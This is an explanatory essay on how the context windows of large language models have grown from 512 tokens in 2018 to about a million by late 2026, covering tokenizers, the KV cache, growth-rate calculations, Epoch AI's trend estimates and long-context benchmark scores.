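# How Fast AI Context Windows Have Grown, and Whether the Growth Will Continue

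## What a context window is and how its growth is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the preceding text. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, had a window of 512 tokens, about a page of English. As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept about a million tokens, enough for several novels.

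Training stores a great deal of general knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But a model can use a particular contract, a company's private code or the start of a long conversation only if that text, or some summary of it, is in the context window. Developers have therefore competed on window length, and how much of a long job a model can work with at once depends partly on whether windows keep growing.

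### Tokens and everyday sizes

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and a capital letter or a leading space can change where the text is split. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The ratio is different for other languages.

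The rule for converting tokens to words depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic introduced a new one with its model Claude Opus 4.7, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens now hold roughly 555,000 English words, down from about 750,000. A window that stayed at a million tokens across that change therefore holds about a quarter less English prose.

Google's developer guide *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average English novels, the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes, or 50,000 lines of code. The estimate for code is the least certain of these. Google assumes lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens each, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts 10 tokens a line, which would fit 100,000 lines into a million tokens.

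A day of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, is harder to measure in tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. The attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the longest reached 877 million, although none of the models had a window above about a million. The totals can exceed the window because an agent calls its model again after each step, and each call resends the history so far. If that history averages 100,000 tokens and the agent makes 272 calls, the total is 27.2 million tokens, most of them the same text counted many times. The total therefore measures how much the model processed, and is a poor guide to the window size the job needed.

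The window also holds more than the user's text. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, every earlier message, tool results, images, documents, and the answer, including any reasoning the model writes before it. Some developers limit input and output separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification divides the model's 1,050,000-token window into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, so a document of a million tokens does not fit.

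Anthropic's programming interface rejects a request if the input alone is too long, and it cuts off an answer that reaches the limit partway through. Most people never see either happen because chat and coding products act before the limit is reached. They usually use compaction, in which the product has the model summarize the conversation so far and replaces the original with the summary. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that the summary may drop details.

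### What happens when a model reads a long input

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. In each attention layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what the token offers to others, and the value holds the content it passes on. To process a token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

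output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query of the current token, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. This is full attention. Some newer designs use sparse attention, which saves work by comparing each token with only a selected part of the earlier text.

A model processes a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it works through the whole input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process many of them in parallel. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. By then, it has computed a key and a value for every input token in every attention layer, which the system keeps in memory as the KV cache. The model never needs to recompute them, because each token draws only on the text before it and later text doesn't change its key or value.

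The model then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. For each new token, it computes one query, one key and one value per layer, compares the query with all the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. A 1,000-token answer to a 900,000-token input therefore requires about 1,000 passes through a cache of 900,000 entries per layer. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole input again for every token it wrote.

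A long input therefore makes the user wait longer for the answer to begin. It also takes up more memory, because the cache grows with every token and stays in memory until the answer is finished. Epoch AI measured the delay before the first token from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at about 1.3 seconds for an input of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for 850,000. Those times include network and queueing delays as well as prefill.

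Providers can also keep the cache from one request to the next, a service they sell as prompt caching. This makes an agent's constant re-sending affordable. For GPT-6 Astra prompts of up to 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of fresh input and $1 per million tokens of cached input. Caching saves money and time, but cached tokens still take up as much of the window as any others.

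### Three lengths that share one name

People use "context length" for at least three quantities. The maximum window is the longest one the developer offers for a model, and it is the number in announcements and specification sheets. The default window is the length a product allows before it cuts or summarizes the history. The usable length is the longest input with which the model still does a stated task at a stated accuracy.

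The first two can differ by a factor of four for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have a maximum window of 1.05 million tokens, but OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default compacts the history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's defaults vary by product. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Fable 5 has a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat application and a million in the coding tool Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 has a million in the office assistant Cowork, but Cowork compacts the conversation at 500,000.

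Usable length can fall much further below the maximum. Accuracy tends to decline as the input grows, and Epoch AI measured the input length at which a model's accuracy on two long-text tests drops to 80%, here called the 80% length. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025 with a window of 10 million tokens, had an 80% length of 464 tokens. OpenAI's o3, released the same month with a window one-fiftieth as long (200,000 tokens), had an 80% length of about 126,000 tokens, more than 200 times Scout's. Harder tests would give lower figures for both models, so a usable length means little unless the test is named.

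These lengths can grow at different rates because different things limit them. The maximum window depends on how much text the developer has trained the model to accept and how much it is willing to let customers use. What the developer offers customers can be the tighter limit. In Google's *What is a long context window?*, written when the company was presenting a 1-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of its engineers mentioned 10 million tokens in internal research.

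Companies choose a product's default context window based on cost, speed and quality, and they can raise it in a day without releasing a new model. For example, when Anthropic made the million-token window generally available for Claude Opus 4.6, a model already in use, Claude Code switched to it automatically for customers on several plans, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

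Usable length depends on how well the model has learned in training to find and combine distant pieces of text, so it can change while the window stays the same size. Google released four preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, all with a window of a million tokens. In Epoch AI's data, their 80% lengths range from about 14,000 tokens to about 877,000, and they fell before they rose. The highest figure is an extrapolation, because one of the two tests stops at 192,000 tokens. Some of the spread is probably measurement noise.

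### The growth factor and the doubling time

To compare growth over periods of different lengths, it helps to convert everything to a yearly rate. If a length goes from L₁ to L₂ in t years, the growth factor, the number by which the length is multiplied in one year, is

g = (L₂/L₁)^(1/t)

and the time the length takes to double, in years, is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A growth factor of 2 means a doubling every year, and a growth factor of 10 means a doubling about every three and a half months.

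The two windows from the opening paragraph can serve as an example. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on sequences of up to 512 tokens. Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of exactly 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox, a third-party guide. The second window is 2,048 times the first, or 11 doublings. Over the 8.5 years from June 2018 to December 2026, that gives an annual growth factor of 2,048^(1/8.5), or about 2.5, and a doubling time of 0.77 years, a little over nine months.

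Replacing Google's figure with OpenAI's 1,050,000 leaves this average growth factor at 2.5 after rounding. If a token today holds a quarter less text than one did in 2018, as in Anthropic's change of tokenizer, the factor falls only to 2.4. The average doesn't show when the growth happened. It would be 2.5 whether windows grew steadily for 8.5 years or did all their growing in the first six.

The choice of dates matters far more over short periods. In Epoch AI's data, the longest window was 32,000 tokens in mid-June 2023, 100,000 four weeks later, and 10 million in April 2025. The window therefore grew by a factor of 24 a year if measured from June 2023, but 14 if measured from July. Fitting a line to the logarithm of window length against release date for many models makes the result less dependent on any single release. Epoch AI did this for models released from mid-2023 to mid-2025 whose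 windows were among the ten longest when they came out, and found growth of about 30 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50.

Estimates that windows have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and by a factor of 30 a year differ because they cover different periods and count different models. The figure of 2.5 is based on leading general-purpose models, the ones most people use. Counting every model would include LTM-2-mini, a research prototype with a window of 100 million tokens that the coding startup Magic announced in August 2024. Magic never released it to the public, according to *Concepts & capability filters* from the catalogue LLM Reference. Growth from 512 tokens to 100 million in 6.2 years is a factor of 7.1 a year. The same catalogue also lists a model with no fixed limit, and including it would make the growth factor impossible to calculate.

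The typical model's window grew more slowly. Half of the 14 models from 2023 in Epoch AI's table had windows of 16,000 tokens or less. For the first half of 2025, counting each model once, the median was about 130,000. The two groups are roughly a year and a half apart, so the growth factor is about 4 per year. The factor of 30 comes from the same table and covers nearly the same period. Part of the difference is real, since the longest windows grew faster than the rest. Another part comes from the ten-longest rule, which almost any model satisfies at the start of a data set. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 4,000-token window counts among the ten longest because the table held only five models at that point. Such entries lower the start of the fitted line and make it steeper.

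| Series | Start | End | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models | 512 tokens, June 2018 | 1,048,576 tokens, December 2026 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Longest finite window of any announced model | 512 tokens, June 2018 | 100 million tokens, August 2024 | 7.1 | 4 months |
| Ten longest at release, Epoch AI's fitted line | mid-2023 | mid-2025 | 30 | 2.4 months |
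| Median model in Epoch AI's table | 16,000 tokens, 2023 | 130,000 tokens, first half of 2025 | about 4 | 6 months |

Which series to use depends on the question. The longest announced window is evidence of what engineers can build, though nobody outside the company could test the one announced for LTM-2-mini. The first row shows what a customer can buy from a leading developer. A forecast also has to name its series, because windows could grow tenfold in a year in research prototypes but not in any model on general sale.

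## How fast the longest windows have grown since 2018

The windows of leading general-purpose models have grown by an average factor of 2.5, but very unevenly. They doubled about once a year at first, then grew about sixtyfold in the 14 months to May 2024. The leading models of late 2026 have windows about half as long as the longest in May 2024.

| Model | Developer | Date | Maximum window (tokens) |
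|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 512 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 4,096 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 8,192 (32,768 for some customers) |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 128,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 |
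| Gemini 1.5 Pro, preview | Google | February 2024 | 1 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 2 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10 million |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1,047,576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, beta | Anthropic | August 2025 | 1 million |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 1,050,000 |
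| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 2026 | 1,048,576 |

### From 512 tokens to 2 million

The early rows are all for OpenAI models, and the blogger Matt Rickard collected them in 2023. He reports in *The Context Length Observation* that GPT-2's window was twice as long as GPT-1's, and GPT-3's was twice as long as GPT-2's.

Sources disagree about the context window of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Rickard gives 4,096 tokens, while Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gives 8,192 for ChatGPT at its release in November 2022. The lower figure is more likely, because Epoch AI lists the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 at 4,000 tokens, with a separate 16,000-token version, and OpenAI is unlikely to have halved the window of its main product in between. The higher figure may come from confusion with GPT-4, whose standard window is 8,192 tokens. The growth rates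 below use GPT-3 and GPT-4 as endpoints, so the disagreement doesn't affect them.

GPT-4 launched in March 2023 with two context window sizes, a standard 8,192 tokens and a longer 32,768 that few customers could use at first. Rickard lists a 16,384-token window between them, but Epoch AI lists that window under GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Competition then sped up the growth. Anthropic's Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens in July 2023. That November, OpenAI offered 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic offered 200,000 with Claude 2.1. Google had been well behind, with a limit of 30,720 input tokens for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the next version accepted 1,048,576, or 34 times as many, according to *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, the running notes of a programmer named Willison.

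The date of that jump depends on what counts as a release, because a company can have a longer window working well before it releases it. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it planned a general release with 128,000 tokens and offered a million in a limited preview. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models with 200,000 tokens, but said that all three could accept more than a million and that it might let selected customers use that length. Willison records that Anthropic opened a million-token window to a wider group only in August 2025, 17 months after that launch.

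Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's research assistant NotebookLM, described similar growth during the fast years. In a November 2024 remark quoted by Willison, he said the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window when it started in the summer of 2022 and could now fit 1.5 million. That is a thousandfold increase in a little over two years, or a growth factor of about 19 per year.

### Growth by period

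Splitting the history at its turning points gives these rates:

| Period | Longest window at start and end | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to May 2020 | 512 to 2,048 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| May 2020 to March 2023 | 2,048 to 32,768 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| March 2023 to May 2024 | 32,768 to 2 million | 31 | 2.4 months |
| May 2024 to November 2026, leading general-purpose models | 2 million to 1.05 million | 0.8 | none |
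| May 2024 to November 2026, counting Llama 4 Scout | 2 million to 10 million | 1.9 | 13 months |

The longest context windows doubled twice between 2018 and May 2020, four more times by March 2023, and almost six more times by May 2024, when they peaked. Those last 14 months were about a fifth of the period but included half of the doublings. The longest window has since halved, so 11 doublings separate GPT-1 from Gemini 4.

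The growth factors for the second and third periods depend on which version of GPT-4 is counted. Using the standard window of 8,192 tokens instead of the longer one gives a factor of only 1.6 a year up to March 2023, and then about 100 a year until May 2024. Either way, growth accelerated sharply in 2023.

The factor of 0.8 for the last period reflects a single cut by Google, from 2 million tokens to 1 million, rather than a steady decline. Measured from the million-token preview of February 2024, the factor is almost exactly 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 1,048,576 tokens then, and Gemini 4 Neon has a window of the same size now. Gemini 4 Neon's window also has to hold the answer, so the room for input has shrunk slightly.

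### The plateau since May 2024

Google took the lead, then moved to shorter windows. In Epoch AI's table, Google's last model with a 2-million-token window is Gemini 2.0 Pro, from February 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March with 1 million.

OpenAI's context window grew, shrank and grew again. GPT-4.1 had a window of 1,047,576 tokens in April 2025, but GPT-5.2, the company's newest model at the end of that year, had 400,000, as Understanding AI noted. The window returned to a million tokens with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. Anthropic expanded its window last and most gradually. It kept its standard window at 200,000 tokens from Claude 2.1 onward, and at first offered the million-token beta for Claude Sonnet 4 only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credits.

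By the end of the first quarter of 2026, customers could get a million-token window from five companies, in the leading models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the five models had more. AI Central's *The million token models* describes that quarter as the end of a race, but this overstates how sudden the change was, because Maverick had come out with a million tokens in April 2025 and Google had offered that length since 2024.

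The same is true of the newest models from the three leading American developers:

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis gives its window as a million tokens in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the same as for Fable 5.1.
- GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry, gives it 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Both limits are the same as in the previous version, GPT-6 Astra.
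- Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced, and added Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Both have the 1,048,576-token window that AI Toolbox lists for the whole Gemini 4 range.

These companies released many new models between early 2024 and late 2026. The models became far more capable, but the longest context windows did not get longer.

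The longest windows have plateaued, but companies that started with shorter ones have kept extending them. OpenAI's flagship window has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since May 2024, when GPT-4o had 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, from 200,000 tokens to a million. OpenAI's growth has been close to the long-run average, with a dip in 2025.

Cheaper models have caught up as well. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for simple, high-volume work such as sorting and routing messages, also has a million-token window, and its input prices start at 10 cents per million tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). Input for Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million. Google's models all have windows of about the same length, so buyers now choose among them by reasoning quality, speed and price, according to AI Toolbox.

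### What changes if longer specialist windows count

Llama 4 Scout, with a window of 10 million tokens, is the main exception among models that the public could use. Meta released it on the same day as Maverick, which is larger (400 billion weights to Scout's 109 billion) but has a window of a million tokens. Scout is a general-purpose model but was never among the strongest, so people couldn't get the best available answers with 10 million tokens of input.

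If Scout counts, the longest window has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year since May 2024. If it doesn't, and the longest window is 4 million tokens, the factor is 1.3. Both are well below the factor of 31 a year in the preceding period, and below the 2.7 a year before that. With Scout included, the longest window went from 2 million to 10 million tokens by April 2025 and has not grown since.

If announced prototypes are included, the slowdown comes earlier, with growth even faster in mid-2024 and then stopping. In August 2024, Magic announced LTM-2-mini with a context window of 100 million tokens, 50 times Google's figure from three months earlier.

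So the choice of models affects how high the plateau is and when it began, but the pace of 2023 and early 2024 did not continue in any of these series.

### Rickard's doubling rule

Rickard proposed a rule for context length modeled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that OpenAI's context length has doubled every year on average for five years, but his formal statement of the rule is that the longest windows should double about every two years.

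His own figures don't fit either version. They run from 512 tokens in 2018 to 128,000 in 2023, which is an increase of 250 times in five years:

g = 250^(1/5) ≈ 3.0

Calculated from the actual months of release, the longest window grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At a factor of 3, the window doubles every seven and a half months. If it had doubled every year from 512 tokens in 2018, it would have reached only 16,384 by 2023, and if it had doubled every two years, it would have reached fewer than 3,000.

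The yearly version does fit part of his list. It's exact from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and fairly close up to the standard GPT-4, where the factor is 1.8. It doesn't fit the last item, GPT-4 Turbo, which has a window of 128,000 tokens.

Oddly, the rule of yearly doubling then proved a good forecast. Doubling GPT-4 Turbo's window every year from its release gives 1,024,000 tokens in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month with 1,050,000. Tripling every year, which his data supported, would have given about 3.5 million, and doubling every two years about 360,000.

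The yearly rule was accurate for late 2026 mostly by luck. OpenAI passed a million tokens in April 2025, when the rule would have predicted about 350,000, but had fallen back to 400,000 by the end of that year. The rule predicted neither the fast growth nor the plateau that followed, and the two errors happened to cancel out by late 2026.

### What Epoch AI's factor of 30 measures

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 times a year rests on more data and a clear method. The institute started from 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025, and fitted its line to those that passed the ten-longest rule:

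log₁₀(window) = a + b × (release date in years)

The growth factor is 10^b. The line accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.76). Epoch AI estimated the interval of 10 to 50 by drawing a thousand random samples from the models in its dataset, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line to each.

The published table marks 38 of the 123 models as among the ten longest. Repeating the fit on those 38 gives the same R² of 0.76 and a growth factor of about 26, so the published 30 is presumably this result rounded to one digit. It is then easy to test how much the result depends on particular models:

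| Models included | Number | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| All marked as among the ten longest | 38 | 26 |
| Without the two 4,000-token models | 36 | 22 |
| Without the five models of 8,000 tokens or less | 33 | 18 |
| Without the first ten models in the table | 28 | 33 |
| Without Llama 4 Scout | 37 | 23 |
| Only from May 24, 2024, onward | 12 | 4 |
| Only from May 24, 2024, without Llama 4 Scout | 11 | 1.4 |

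The two 4,000-token models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-70B, qualified only because the table was still nearly empty. Including them raises the factor only from 22 to 26. Removing all five models with windows of 8,000 tokens or less lowers it to 18, but this second test is too harsh because it removes short windows only from the early end, which necessarily flattens the line.

A more even-handed test is to drop all of the first ten models, since any of them would have qualified. The growth factor then rises to 33. Dropping them removes the long windows of Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 along with the short ones, and the line starts among models with 32,000 tokens, many of which still made the top ten in early 2024. The start of the data set therefore affects the estimate somewhat but doesn't explain it. All these results lie within Epoch AI's interval of 10 to 50, and "tens of times a year" is a fair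 description of growth over the two years as a whole.

The last two rows of the table matter more. Starting from the date of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2-million-token entry, the same method gives a factor of about 4, or only 1.4 without Scout. These figures are rough because they rest on a dozen models, but the slowdown is visible without any fitting. Of the 90 models in the table released after that date, only Scout has a window longer than 2 million tokens. Epoch AI's data ended a year into the slowdown, and a single line through the whole period averaged it with the surge before it.

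The data has two other weaknesses. First, Epoch AI combined window lengths from Artificial Analysis with release dates from its own database, and some of those dates belong to later versions of a model. GPT-4 Turbo is dated April 2024, though OpenAI had offered its 128,000-token window since November 2023. If windows grow 30 times a year, they grow fourfold in those five months. Second, the method can misdate windows that grow after a model's release. The table lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 200,000 tokens, which was correct in June 2025. Two months later the same model had a million-token window, and a table made then could have dated that window to May, when the model was released.

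The other weakness is that the models aren't independent. Eleven of the 38 have windows of a million tokens or more, and nine of those are Google's. The upper end of the line therefore mostly reflects one company's decision in 2024, which carried over to its later models. Random sampling treats the nine as separate evidence, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than 10 to 50.

### The trend carried forward to late 2026

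Epoch AI presented its figure as a description of the past, but a growth rate invites extrapolation. Starting from the 2 million tokens of May 2024 and going forward two and a half years gives

2 million × 30^2.5 ≈ 10 billion tokens

for November 2026. By Google's measure of eight novels per million tokens, that would hold about 80,000 novels. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, a factor of 10 a year, gives about 630 million tokens.

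This starting point is arguably too high. The fitted line runs through the middle of the ten longest windows, and in May 2024 it was at only about 210,000 tokens, a tenth of Google's record. If the line continues to rise 26-fold a year, it reaches about 700 million tokens in November 2026. This extrapolation is fairer, and its result is near the low end of the first one's range.

The leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. The fairer figure is almost 700 times too high, and the simple extrapolation at 30 times a year is more than 9,000 times too high. Even the lowest of the three figures is 63 times Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens and 6 times LTM-2-mini's 100 million.

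Readers could not have predicted this from Epoch AI's interval, which shows how much the slope would vary with a different selection of models from the same two years, assuming they all follow one steady trend. Whether the trend would hold after June 2025 depended on what longer windows cost and how many customers wanted them.

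## How fast the length models can use has grown

Since mid-2025, the windows of the leading models have stayed at a million tokens or less, but the models have become much better at using them. Epoch AI measures how reliably models can pick the right passage out of eight similar ones. In June 2025, the top model could do this more than 80% of the time only in inputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. By late 2026, models from OpenAI and Meta could do it in inputs of up to about a million. Models have also improved at connecting facts from across the input, but their scores on such tasks still fall noticeably as the input grows.

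### How Epoch AI calculates the 80% length

Epoch AI uses two tests. Fiction.liveBench tests how well a model understands a story, with inputs of up to 192,000 tokens. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can find the right passage among similar ones in a long conversation. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea, ask for another much later, and then ask the model to repeat the second poem. The similar passages are called "needles". Epoch AI chose the two-needle version, which has only one wrong candidate. The eight-needle version has seven and is much harder.

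The calculation has four steps:

1. For each model and test, Epoch AI fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length: accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(length). Accuracy falls with length, so b is negative.
2. It finds the length at which the line crosses 80%, which is 10^((80 − a)/b). It discards results below 50 tokens, because such a model can't do the task even on short inputs.
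3. If a model took only one test, Epoch AI estimates its length on the other from the relationship between the two tests across models.
4. It averages the two lengths.

Suppose a model scores 95% on inputs of 1,000 tokens and 65% on inputs of 100,000. It loses 15 points with each tenfold increase in length, so its 80% length on that test is 10,000 tokens.

This method turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in length when the line is nearly flat. If the model in the example scored 5 points higher at every length, its 80% length would roughly double, to 22,000 tokens. For a model that loses only 5 points per tenfold increase in length, the same gain would multiply the 80% length by ten. The 80% length is therefore least certain for the models that handle long inputs best.

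The last two steps add more uncertainty. Only 30 models took both tests, so at least 21 of the 51 lengths in Epoch AI's table depend on an estimated second result, and the relationship used for those estimates is weak (R² = 0.37). Averaging also favors the longer of the two lengths. A model that reaches 80% at 10,000 tokens on one test and at a million on the other gets an 80% length of 505,000 tokens, about 50 times the length at which it drops below 80% on the first test.

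### Where the 250-fold rise comes from

Epoch AI reported that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. Its fitted line shows this length growing 3,000-fold a year, or doubling about every month, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year. The same kind of fit showed maximum context windows growing 30-fold a year.

The best 80% length in the table rose by about half as much:

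| Date | Model with the longest 80% length so far | 80% length (tokens) | Multiple of first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6,855 | 1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 19,614 | 2.9 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 122,505 | 18 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 125,941 | 18 |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 141,892 | 21 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 876,930 | 128 |

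The figure of 250 probably comes from the fitted line. A new fit to the 30 models marked as among the ten best at release reproduces the published R² of 0.59 and gives a growth factor of about 2,900 per year. Over the 254 days between the first and last of these releases, the line rises from about 275 tokens to about 71,000, a factor of 258. The record was 25 times higher than the line at the start and 12 times higher at the end.

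The line starts low because, as with windows, the first ten models all qualified automatically, including Qwen Turbo at 57 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 76. Dropping the first ten made little difference to the growth factor for windows. Here it raises the factor from 2,900 to about 200,000, because the other 20 models cover only four and a half months, during which the best scores jumped. Dropping only the newest model, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, halves the factor to about 1,500.

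That one model, whose score is partly extrapolated, also accounts for most of the record's rise. The record had risen 21-fold before it and 128-fold after it. The noise in such scores can be large. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one labeled experimental and the other preview, both have March 25 in their names and may well be the same model, but their 80% lengths are 122,505 and 13,643 tokens.

Some of the rise came from models starting to reason before they answer. Four models appear in the table twice, once with the label "8k", which seems to mean that the model could write up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer. Their 80% lengths are four to eight times longer in the "8k" entries. For example, Claude Opus 4 rises from 2,530 tokens to 10,562, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18,442 to 141,892. OpenAI's o1, which set the record in December 2024, was one of the first models trained to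 reason this way. A developer can gain from introducing reasoning only once, although later models may reason better.

Growth at this rate also had to stop soon. Another year of 3,000-fold growth would have taken the record from 877,000 tokens to 2.6 billion, and no model can use more text than fits in its window. After June 2025, further progress could show up only on harder tests, which left plenty of room for improvement. With eight needles, the same Gemini model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, the shortest setting mentioned.

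Epoch AI concluded only that usable length was probably growing faster than context windows, though the rate is hard to estimate precisely. The data supports that conclusion, since the record grew at a rate of about 100 times a year even without the June model.

### Chroma's test of length alone

A model's score can fall on longer inputs because the question gets harder, not because of the length itself. Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tried to separate the two effects in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) by keeping each task the same and varying only the amount of text around it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

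Chroma's main experiments extended a common test called needle in a haystack, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long document. Models score almost perfectly on the usual version, where the question and the sentence share many words. Chroma wrote eight possible answer sentences for each question, some worded much less like the question than others. It placed each sentence at 11 positions in documents of eight lengths, made up of either essays or research papers.

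On short documents, the stronger models did well even when the answer was worded differently from the question. Accuracy fell as the documents grew, and it fell faster when the two were worded less alike. The question and answer were the same at every length, so the added text must have caused the decline. The answer's position in the document made no notable difference.

Another experiment added distractors, which are sentences that almost answer the question. The model had to find the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the document might also contain advice from a professor, or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

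Chroma also tested whether an answer is harder to find when it resembles the surrounding text. Such answers were harder to find in the essays, but the resemblance made hardly any difference in the research papers. Chroma drew no general conclusion from two topics.

Chroma has a commercial interest in these results. It sells retrieval software, which searches a collection of documents and passes only the relevant parts to the model, and that software is more valuable if models handle long inputs badly. But Chroma published its code, so others can rerun the experiments. Epoch AI also found that accuracy falls as inputs get longer, using data from other people's tests.

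### Eight-needle scores in 2026

By early 2026, several companies offered context windows of a million tokens, but their models differed widely in how well they used them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March comparison, reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a revised test. Latent.Space's newsletter *Context Drought*, from the same month, reported 78.3% for Opus 4.6 and described it as a new high for long inputs. The two Opus figures may come from different runs or settings.

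Later models did much better:

| Model | Developer | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | – | 76–78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 100% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 66.3% | 55.5% |
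| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from the website CodingFleet, those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and those for the Muse models from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta doesn't give the number of needles, but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to OpenAI's eight-needle results, so its figures almost certainly come from the same test. The Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 scores are for a million tokens rather than the range, so small differences between them and the other scores are unreliable.

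In June 2025, the top model on Epoch AI's measure scored above 80% on the eight-needle test only for inputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored far above 80% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. The length models can use therefore grew by a factor of 64 to 125 in 15 months, or about 30 to 50 per year. This is a rough estimate, because the two results may come from different versions of the test. The leading models' context windows hardly changed over the same period.

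Progress was uneven. Anthropic's score fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favor of honesty. OpenAI's score doubled with GPT-5.5, didn't change with GPT-5.6 Sol, and rose by more than 22 points with GPT-6 Astra. Willison said OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing challenge.

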